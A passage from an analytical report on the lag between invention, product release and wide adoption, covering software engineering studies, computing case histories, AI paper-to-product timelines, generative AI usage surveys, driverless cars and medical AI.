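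But people often think they have everything they need when they don't. In November 1951 Bing Crosby's company, where Mullin then worked, showed reporters a blurred recording of aeroplanes, and its publicity man predicted commercial video recorders within a year. According to Invention & Technology, he repeated the prediction at the end of 1952. The company never produced one, and Ampex didn't until 1956. Four decades earlier, an engineer at General Electric had built what two later writers called an excellent working model of the modern fluorescent lamp. It lacked the heated electrodes that would make the lamp efficient, and the product didn't go on sale for another 26 years.

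Suppose a forecaster judges that no part is missing and that seven years of work remain. If such judgements are wrong one time in four, and the one missing part then adds 20 years, the expected lag is 7 + 0.25 × 20, or 12 years, almost as long as the 13-year average for all inventions. The median is still seven years, so the forecaster should expect the product fairly soon but allow for a one-in-four chance of a much longer wait.

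## How long have software and computing innovations taken?

In the best-known measurement, the lag for software averages 17 years. One might expect it to be among the shortest on record, because software developers skip some of the stages that delay drugs and aircraft parts. A program needs no factory and seldom needs a regulator's approval, and anyone can copy it for almost nothing.

### Redwine and Riddle's 17 years

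In the early 1980s the US Defense Department worried that new software techniques were spreading too slowly for the large systems it was buying. Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, set out to learn how long such techniques took to go from an idea to common professional use, and how to speed them up. They collected histories of 17 technologies, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and divided each history into six phases. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes the phases and the events that separate them:

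| Phase | What happens | What marks its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers explore ideas | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate informally, with solutions to parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration with a clear solution |
| 3. Development and extension | Developers try the technology out and generalise it | A usable version |
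| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers apply it to real problems and write training materials | Use outside the group that developed it |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A wider group does the same | Substantial evidence that it is valuable |
| 6. Popularization | Companies sell and support it | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) reports that software technologies took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23. Going from a developed technology to wide availability took 7.5 years on average. If both averages cover the same cases and end at the same point, going from a concept to a developed technology took about 9.5 years on average.

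Riddle had given a similar figure, "eighteen plus or minus three", in a 1984 article. Fowler and Levine wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (1993) that radical software innovations normally take 20 years. They cited Redwine's earlier work, so their figure isn't independent confirmation.

The 17 years can't be compared directly with Enos's median of eight, because Redwine and Riddle stopped counting much later than the first sale. For example, Bell Laboratories began licensing the Unix operating system to universities in 1973, but Redwine and Riddle dated its popularization to 1982.

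### How solid is the average?

Pfleeger objected that Redwine and Riddle had defined "technology" imprecisely, mixing processes, standards and products. Their sample includes Unix, a product that a computer centre can install, and structured programming, a habit of building programs from nested blocks and loops instead of jumping from line to line. It also includes a US Air Force regulation on buying software, and entire fields such as compiler construction, the design of programs that translate code into machine instructions. There is little reason to expect all of these to have the same typical lag.

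Only six of the 14 technologies whose progress Locklear lists had reached popularization by 1985, so the average time to popularization can also cover at most six of them. The other eight would probably have raised the average. One of these was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Researchers had worked on it since the 1960s, and in a set of slides the computer scientist Bowen (2025) still described formal methods as little used in practice, except for safety and security.

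The start date matters here too. *Information Technology Innovation*, a 2020 report from the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) committee on computing research, gives origins for three of the six finished technologies, and each has at least two plausible starting points:

| Technology and year of popularization | Earlier start | Lag | Later start | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
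| Unix, 1982 | Its forerunner Multics, 1964 | 18 | Work begins at Bell Laboratories, 1969 | 13 |
| Structured programming, 1976 | The language Algol 60, 1960 | 16 | Edsger Dijkstra's note against the "goto" statement, 1968 | 8 |
| Smalltalk-80, 1983 | The language Simula 67, 1967 | 16 | The first Smalltalk, 1972 | 11 |

Each of the three lags falls within the usual 15 to 20 years when counted from the earlier start, but not from the later one. Accounts of Redwine and Riddle's study disagree about which event they counted from. Pfleeger says the longest case starts at concept formulation, while Locklear says it starts at basic research, one phase earlier.

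Redwine and Riddle were more cautious than many people who quote them. Locklear reports that they thought they had too few cases to establish a normal lag, and that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

### Attempts to apply the model again

Later researchers mostly applied the six phases to a single field instead of collecting a new sample. In *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, Shaw and Clements (2006) applied them to software architecture, the study of how to organise large programs. They dated basic research from 1985, concept formulation from 1992 and popularization from 2000, and concluded that the field fitted the model fairly well. It does if one counts from 1985, which gives a lag of 15 years. Counting from concept formulation, as Pfleeger does, gives only eight years, less than the shortest lag in the original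 study. Shaw and Clements also deliberately left out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s, and counting from a 1974 paper that they credit with a central idea would give 26 years.

Locklear found similar studies of robot software, project management and programs that adapt to changing conditions. Several of these sort published papers into phases, which shows what researchers were working on but not how many programmers had adopted it.

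The Coding Horror post *Fifty Years of Software Development*, by the programmer Jeff Atwood, applies the model to version control, which records every change to a program's code. The program CVS came out in 1986, and Atwood judged that it took another 15 years to become mainstream, "exactly as predicted". But Atwood counted from a finished program, whereas Redwine and Riddle counted from a concept. Bell Laboratories had a version-control program in 1972, and counting from then would make the lag nearly 30 years.

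### Charts of billion-dollar industries

In 1995 the computing board of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a chart linking university and company research to the industries that grew out of it. The chart was nicknamed "tire tracks" for its appearance. A new industry counted if it had more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012). Personal computers passed that mark in the mid-1980s, as the computer scientist Hill notes, about a dozen years after Xerox built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display.

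The board revised the chart several times, most recently in 2020. The National Academies give no average lag. They write that the time from early research to a successful product can run to decades, and that it is hard to know in advance which research will pay off quickly. The dates they list for individual technologies bear this out:

- Stanford researchers began designing a simplified processor in 1981, and a company they founded released a commercial version in 1985, four years later.
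- Xerox's laboratory invented Ethernet, a way of connecting nearby computers, in 1974, and the company 3Com sold its first product in 1981, seven years later.
- Universities were linking ordinary computers into clusters in the early 1990s, and Amazon began renting out computing power on demand in 2006, roughly 15 years later.
- Simula 67 introduced many of the ideas of object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on it. Sun Microsystems released Java, which made the approach routine for many programmers, in 1995, 28 years later.

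As a source of base rates, the chart has the same survivorship bias as lists of famous inventions. People also used it in presentations to Congress to argue that the computer industry needed publicly funded research, and a long trail of early university work supports that argument well.

### The mouse and the "long nose"

Bill Buxton, a researcher at Microsoft, described the slow early years of an innovation as its "long nose". His main example was the computer mouse. Douglas Engelbart's group in California built the first one in the mid-1960s, but it didn't become standard equipment until around 1995. Early users could see that it was useful, but it needed graphical displays, faster processors, and operating systems and applications designed for pointing. Buxton concluded that any technology likely to matter in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old.

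The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in The Dish's *The Laboratory Lag* (2013), wrote that breakthroughs in computing typically take thirty years to go from the first laboratory prototype to commercial ubiquity. He counted self-driving cars from 2005, when one first drove a long distance by itself, so by his rule they would be ubiquitous around 2035.

These rules are easy to satisfy in hindsight, because almost every successful program has an ancestor ten or thirty years older, and whoever tells the history can decide how far back to go. For example, Locklear describes a study of the spreadsheet that started with Richard Mattessich, an accounting professor who proposed computerised budget sheets in the early 1960s. The first spreadsheet for ordinary customers, VisiCalc, went on sale about 18 years later, in 1979. But its designer, Dan Bricklin, had the idea in 1978, so the lag could equally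 be one year.

### Eight cases

The table below gives separate dates for first release and wide use. The releases are well-known early ones, and some had obscure predecessors, such as a mouse that a German company was already selling in 1968. The dates of wide use are rough judgements, whereas Gross and colleagues measured when use reached 20% of its peak.

| Innovation | Idea or first version | Early product or release | Wide use | Years to release | Years to wide use |
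|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage collection (automatic reuse of memory that a program no longer needs) | 1959 | Lisp, 1960 | Late 1990s | 1 | About 40 |
| Spreadsheet | 1961 | VisiCalc, 1979 | Late 1980s | 18 | About 27 |
| Graphical interface with a mouse | 1964 | Xerox Star, 1981 | About 1995 | 17 | About 31 |
| Relational database (data in linked tables) | 1970 | Oracle, 1979 | Late 1980s | 9 | About 18 |
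| Public-key cryptography (secret messages between people who share no secret key) | 1976 | Lotus Notes, 1989 | Late 1990s | 13 | About 22 |
| World Wide Web | 1989 | Public release, 1991 | Late 1990s | 2 | About 9 |
| Containers (packages that isolate a program and hold what it needs to run) | 1999 | FreeBSD jails, 2000 | Late 2010s | 1 | About 19 |
| MapReduce (splitting one calculation across thousands of computers) | 2003 | Hadoop, 2006 | About 2012 | 3 | About 9 |

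The median time from invention was six years to release and about 20 years to wide use. These medians aren't base rates, because the table deliberately mixes slow cases with fast ones. A more informative finding is that a quick release didn't guarantee quick adoption. Garbage collection and containers were both released within about a year, but garbage collection then took roughly four decades to become common, and containers took roughly two.

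### What did the slow cases wait for?

Many of them waited for hardware. A personal workstation with a graphical display cost perhaps $20,000 in 1975, by the National Academies' estimate, while Apple's Macintosh cost $2,495 in 1984. The price had halved three times in nine years, ignoring inflation and the differences between the machines. If prices fall at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate how long an expensive product must wait for a mass market:

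wait = years for the price to halve × log₂(current price / affordable price)

If hardware costs eight times too much and its price halves every three years, the wait is 3 × log₂ 8, or nine years. This makes falling hardware costs easier to forecast than the arrival of a component that nobody yet knows how to make.

Virtual reality needed cheaper parts and new ones. Ivan Sutherland demonstrated a headset with computer-generated images in 1968, but it was heavy and showed only line drawings. The National Academies describe slow progress for three or four decades, until researchers could use lightweight displays, motion sensors from smartphones and navigation methods first developed for missiles and aircraft.

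Garbage collection worked from the start, but it used extra memory and could pause programs while it ran, so most commercial programmers preferred to manage memory by hand. By the time Java brought it to a mass audience in 1995, ordinary computers had enough memory and speed to handle it.

Other innovations were delayed because too few people needed them. Public-key cryptography was most useful to strangers doing business over a network, and few people did that before the web. Patents and American export controls also discouraged its use. Netscape built it into its browser in the mid-1990s to protect online payments, and millions of people then used it without having to learn anything about it.

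Interest in virtual machines, which let one computer behave like several, revived only when people found a new use for them. IBM developed them in the 1960s to share expensive mainframes and offered them as a product from 1972, but research on them had almost vanished by the 1980s. In 1997 a Stanford group revived the idea to make better use of computers with many processors. Virtual machines later proved to be a good way to divide data centres among many customers, which made cloud computing practical. The lag is about six years if measured to the first product, or about 40 if measured to Amazon's cloud service.

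Standards were a smaller obstacle, but they could still delay a product that had to work with other companies' equipment. Fowler and Levine thought software spread slowly partly because missing standards had to be written and incompatible ones revised. 3Com's first Ethernet product came one year after the first Ethernet standard. Containers had existed for more than a decade when Docker, released in 2013, gave developers a convenient common format for packaging and sharing them.

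Almost everything the fast cases needed already existed. Tim Berners-Lee designed the web to run over the internet, whose basic communication rules had been standard since 1983. MapReduce ran on ordinary computers. Google published the method in 2004, and programmers elsewhere wrote a free version, Hadoop, because other web companies also had more data than one machine could handle. Redwine and Riddle had noticed the same pattern, and thought adoption was almost immediate when people already recognised a crucial need.

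### Shipping a program and changing a profession

Pfleeger thought 17 years was far too long for an industry that moved so quickly. In 1997, half of Hewlett-Packard's revenue came from products introduced in the previous two years. The two figures are compatible, because a company can release new products every year while its engineers keep working in much the same way.

Changing how programmers work takes longer because managers and colleagues have to accept the change. A programmer who wanted garbage collection in 1985 would usually have had to switch to a language their employer didn't use, and perhaps rewrite existing programs. In Fowler and Levine's model, people can adopt new skills and procedures within weeks, but changing an organisation's structure or strategy takes months of planning. Redwine and Riddle wrote that many practitioners felt threatened when asked to replace methods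 they had used capably for years.

Gaps in training also slowed adoption. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, estimated that programmers ignored the lessons of the previous few years about half the time, and partly blamed their education. Universities did not widely teach object-oriented programming until the late 1990s, three decades after Simula 67.

A simple model shows how slow this route can be. Suppose that only new graduates learn a method, that they make up 5% of programmers each year, and that the people they replace don't know it. After t years the share who know it is 5t%, so the method reaches Redwine and Riddle's 40% milestone in eight years and the 70% milestone in 14. If people who know the method leave as often as everyone else, the share is:

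share = 1 − 0.95ᵗ

It then takes ten years to reach 40% and more than 23 to reach 70%. Retraining experienced programmers or hiring faster would shorten both times. With graduates making up 10% of the workforce each year, the second version of the model reaches 40% after about five years and 70% after about 11.

Slow adoption is sometimes sensible. Pfleeger describes organisations that rushed to buy tools for automating software design and later found that the tools were no longer on the market. Others trained their staff in methods that didn't solve their problems or suit the way they worked. Some of the 17 years may therefore have been well spent finding out what worked.

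### Did software move faster because nobody had to manufacture it?

Equipping factories and starting production made up a large part of launch costs in Mansfield's survey. A software company avoids almost all of these costs, and it can send a correction to every customer without a recall. The National Academies contrast information technology with sectors where a new product needs years of testing, regulatory work and gradual rollout. These differences help explain how the web and Hadoop reached the public within about three years of the first idea.

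But products made in factories can have short lags too. Most of the Finnish manufacturers in Palmberg's sample were about as quick. Relational databases, which needed no factory, still took about nine years to get from Edgar Codd's 1970 paper to Oracle. Groups at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, spent part of that time building working systems to show that the idea was practical.

Some software also could not spread until other companies had made the hardware for it. Customers could have copied a spreadsheet program for almost nothing in 1965, but they had no personal computers to run it on. The web spread faster partly because many homes and offices already had computers and telephone lines. Methods such as structured programming required no manufacturing and were free to copy, but that did little to persuade programmers to give up old habits. A forecaster would therefore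 learn more from whether a new program runs on machines people already own, and how much they would have to change their work to use it, than from how easily it can be copied.

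## How fast has AI gone from idea to product to use?

Most AI products run on phones and computers that people already own, and someone can try one without changing how they work. Judging by earlier software, they should spread quickly, and they have. AI techniques have typically taken about two years to get from a published paper to a product. Generative AI reached well over a third of working-age Americans within two years of ChatGPT's release, though its effect on the economy is much harder to detect.

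### From paper to product

The table below dates nine well-known techniques by the same rule. The lag starts with the paper that presented the technique in roughly the form products later used. It ends with the first well-known product that relied on the technique and was open to ordinary customers. The last two columns start instead from an older work that had the central idea but worked less well or only on a small scale.

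| Technique | Paper | First well-known product | Lag in years | Older precursor | Lag from precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks that recognise speech | 2009 | Android voice search, 2012 | 3 | 1989 | 23 |
| Deep networks that recognise objects in photos | 2012 | Google+ photo search, 2013 | 1 | 1989 | 24 |
| Neural translation of whole sentences | 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 | 1997 | 19 |
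| Neural speech synthesis | 2016 | Google Assistant, 2017 | 1 | 1987 | 30 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google Search, 2019 | 2 | 2014 | 5 |
| Training on human preferences | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 | 2008 | 14 |
| Looking up documents before answering | 2020 | Perplexity, 2022 | 2 | 2017 | 5 |
| Diffusion (making images out of random noise) | 2020 | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 2 | 2015 | 7 |
| Language models that write code | 2021 | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 1 | 2012 | 10 |
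| Median | | | 2 | | 14 |

The median of two years is a quarter of the eight-year figure from Enos's list, while 14 years is well above it. If the ideas behind transformative AI have already appeared in working form, two years is the better estimate of the wait for a first product. If they exist only as weak demonstrations, the wait could be closer to 14 years.

The lag also depends on the end date chosen. The transformer's lag is about five years if it ends with ChatGPT, but Google was using a transformer to interpret searches by 2019, though few of its users noticed. The 24 years for photo recognition would overstate the wait for a first product, because banks were using a descendant of the 1989 network to read cheques by the mid-1990s.

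Some of the speed comes from who did the research. In at least five of the nine rows, the company behind the product, or a partner or sister company, had also published the paper. Enos found shorter lags when inventors brought their own products to market, and these companies also had an existing audience. Google, for example, could replace the model inside Google Translate without finding new customers.

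The table has the usual survivorship bias. For example, no well-known product uses capsule networks, a much-discussed design that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2017. The rule is also getting harder to apply, because AI companies now often sell a system without publishing the method. GitHub released a preview of Copilot about a week before OpenAI published the paper on the model behind it.

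### From release to many users

Estimates of AI use vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, counts every American aged 18 to 64 who uses generative AI, however rarely. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses the same survey to measure use at work, and The FRED Blog reports how much working time the technology assists. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults how often they use chatbots. For businesses, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the share of firms using AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) also weights firms by number of employees.

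| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all, spring 2026 | 62% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use it for their jobs, May 2026 | 45% | St. Louis Fed |
| Adults who use chatbots daily, June 2026 | About 25% | Pew Research Center |
| Adults who use chatbots several times a day or more, June 2026 | 16% | Pew Research Center |
| Firms that use AI, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
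| Firms that use AI, weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |

The share of working-age adults who use AI at all is still growing steadily. It rose from 45% in the third quarter of 2024 to 62% in the second quarter of 2026. The latest quarterly rise, of almost four percentage points, was the largest in the series. But about half of the adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots.

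The St. Louis Fed describes AI use within jobs as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations is the share at least half. Fewer than 3% of the individual tasks in those occupations have a majority of workers using AI. People who have used AI for six months or more apply it to more of their tasks. This suggests that use will deepen as people learn, though keen users may simply have started earlier.

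The figures for firms are harder to interpret. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so part of any rise across that date comes from the new wording. TechInformed contrasts the 18% of firms using AI with another estimate of 78%, which is weighted by employment. It attributes the gap to large employers adopting earlier, but this explains only part of it. Weighting the Census Bureau's own data by employment raises the share only from 18% to 32%, so most of the remaining gap must come from differences between the surveys.

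Generative AI reached almost every country within days, but firms' use of AI still varies widely. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, even though the same products were sold in both countries.

### Was it faster than the PC and the internet?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of personal computers, the internet and generative AI, counting from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* estimates that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The current version of the series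 puts that figure at 45%. The figure for personal computers was 20% three years after the IBM PC, and the internet reached about the same level after two years.

At work, generative AI at first spread about as fast as computers had. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week, though only 10% had used it every workday. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, when that technology was at a similar age. Generative AI has since spread faster. About 45% of workers used it three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, a share that computers reached only in the early 1990s.

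The comparison slightly favors AI. An office had to spend well over a thousand dollars on a computer and find space for it, whereas anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT for free. Someone counted in the 2026 figure may also have only asked a chatbot to reword one email, which is far less use than a full day at a terminal in 1984.

Generative AI reached widespread use, defined as 20% of peak use, in under two years. This holds even if every adult eventually uses it, which would put the threshold at 20% of adults. The 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied took a median of 18 years from market introduction. But the result for AI depends on counting people rather than hours. If AI eventually assists half of all working hours, the threshold is 10% of hours, and the United States is at 6.3%.

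### From use to output

Software development is the best place to look for an economic effect, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The study counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and accept.

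The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, doubling after roughly nine months. The code changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

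It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month to remove the effect of company-wide changes, and their main estimate fell to a 46% increase at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably close to the best case.

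With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but that wouldn't reveal code that works at first and becomes hard to maintain later. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got anything they wanted.

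In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

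The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, which cannot release software. The fairer comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large drop. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not. Either the extra apps weren't much good or customers hadn't found them yet.

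Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's work substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights for code and human effort, is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. If code rises to 2.4 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 23%. With unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. Doubling both inputs would double output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but models of this kind generally have such a ceiling. The ceiling rises only if AI also takes over or speeds up reviewing, testing and selling.

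### Why the wider economy responds slowly

Across all American workers, reported time savings from AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours, according to The FRED Blog. The latter is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. If workers used all the saved time productively, output per hour would be a little over 2% higher than without AI. Over three and a half years, that is about 0.6% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

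Signs of AI's effect on national productivity may already have appeared. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that the gains seen in individual tasks had not reached national statistics. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data. If he is right, the lag from ChatGPT's release to a detectable effect was just over three years. But a detectable effect is far from a transformation, and AI was not the only thing that changed in those years. Spending on AI also raises economic activity before anyone uses the results. TechInformed reports that five large technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.3% of US GDP.

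The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain slow starts with what they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a month, and then ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is an investment, like buying a machine, but official statistics mostly don't count it as one. If output later rises to 115, measured productivity jumps, and its graph over the whole period looks like a J. The economists estimate that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put US productivity almost 16% above the official level by the end of 2017.

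A technology that follows the J-curve begins with costs and no gains, but so does one that will never pay off. To tell them apart, one has to look for an upturn among the firms that started first. The growing gains at the company He and colleagues studied are what the theory predicts, but this is only one company, unusually keen on AI, and its gains were measured in pull requests rather than profits.

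Electrification is the standard precedent. The economic historian Paul David described how American factories ran their machines from one large steam engine, through shafts and belts that determined where each machine stood. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and builders could lay out factories on one floor in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, almost two decades after the first public power stations, and their share passed half around 1920.

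He and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could have been chance. The newer collections also used more modern programming languages, so age may not explain the difference. If age does explain it, companies won't get much of the gain until they rebuild their old systems. That should take less time than replacing a factory, especially if AI does some of the rebuilding.

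### Driverless cars

Driverless cars, like drugs and aircraft parts, need much of their evidence before the public can use them.

In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert. The best one drove seven. The next year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google hired several veterans of these races for a project that began in 2009 and later became Waymo. Waymo started charging passengers near Phoenix in 2018, mostly with a safety driver in the car, and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. That was 15 years after the successful race and 33 years after a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns had a computer drive a van on an empty motorway in 1987.

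Proving that self-driving cars are safe is slow because serious crashes are rare. Human driving in the United States causes about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be about e^(−1.1m/100,000,000). That chance falls below 5% after roughly 270 million miles, and the test would need more miles if anyone died. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 12 years to cover 270 million miles.

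Waymo has now driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may not describe today's system.

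Freeways took even longer. Waymo first offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It suspended them nationwide in May 2026 after problems in construction zones, then gradually brought them back from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area near San Francisco, and another later tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company again stopped freeway trips everywhere.

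Two recalls followed, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had no fix by November 30. The company reported eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none causing a collision or injury. At that rate, a test fleet a hundredth of the size would have had about one a year, so some faults appear only after a service has grown large.

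In May, Waymo planned to reach a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to SFist (2026). In November it was giving more than half a million a week. Americans make several billion car trips a week, so Waymo's share is roughly one in ten thousand, 21 years after the desert race.

### Medical AI

In medicine, too, writing the software is separate from showing that it is safe. In 2008, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published an evaluation of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, and in 2016 they published one of a version that used deep learning. After a trial with 900 patients, US regulators authorised the product, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It was the first AI system they allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. The lag was ten years from the 2008 evaluation and two from the 2016 one, close to the medians for the nine techniques.

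Authorisation did not bring heavy use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI screening of this kind by mid-2023. Introducing AI for paperwork has proved difficult too, even though it requires no clinical trial. The St. Louis Fed found that 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at work, compared with the 61% predicted by a common measure of what AI can do. It notes that people who work with sensitive records adopt AI far less than predicted, and that privacy rules and the consequences of errors constrain such tasks.

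## Does AI belong in the same reference class?

Most AI products arrived quickly, but driverless cars and medical AI have progressed slowly. This suggests that past technologies may be a good guide to some stages of AI but not others. The stages still ahead are adoption and, if an essential idea is missing, more research.

### Why people and organisations might set the pace

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, they are making a claim about speed. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly, and they offer this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they point out that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

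Kapoor and colleagues place the position on a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies, who expect a century of progress within a few years, score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues try to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they ask how regulators could make trials faster.

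That last step makes the historical lags a less reliable base rate. If institutions determine how long the lag is, people can change it, as governments did for COVID-19 vaccines.

Other writers have drawn similar conclusions from history. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) Narayanan and Kapoor cite, argues that technologies such as electricity raise productivity only after spreading through a country's industries for decades. Timothy B. Lee's rule that a technology takes thirty years to go from laboratory prototype to ubiquity would make transformer-based AI ubiquitous around 2047. Under Bill Buxton's "long nose", a technology that will matter in the next ten years must already be at least ten years old. This gives less support to long timelines, because the transformer turns ten in 2027.

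New models can't do much to confirm or refute the normal-technology position. Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers who were won over by the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that they might have misunderstood the position. It allows for rapid progress in models, so a brilliant model isn't evidence against it either. Better evidence against it would be a steep rise in the share of work that AI does, or in national output, soon after the models improved.

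*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on how long adoption takes. The stronger objections are that AI differs in specific ways from the technologies in the tables.

### Copying, generality and use before release

A company can offer a new model to most of the world on the day it is finished, over networks and devices that people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that availability is not the same as use, and the slow spread of garbage collection and containers after their release supports their point.

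The reply is less convincing for AI agents that can work much as an employee does. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could add to a team without first redesigning the work. Such an agent would avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But even if drop-in agents spread quickly, they might achieve less than they could, at least until they could also redesign the work. Electric motors had the same problem in factories laid out for steam.

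A second difference is that one general model serves many uses. Each product in Enos's list needed its own investors and customers, whereas an improvement to a language model reaches translators, programmers and lawyers at once. A better model could supply the last missing component for thousands of products in the same week.

But electricity and computers were general too, and they were among the slowest technologies to change the economy. Each use needed further inventions, such as the machine tool with a built-in motor. With a language model, some of these inventions are only a page of instructions in plain English. Others, such as a legal rule about who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, are no easier to create than they were for earlier technologies. Generality therefore seems likely to widen the range of lags, with some uses arriving almost immediately and others taking decades.

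AI developers also use their systems before selling them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with far more computing power. Measuring the lag only up to the first sale leaves out whatever those models achieve before then.

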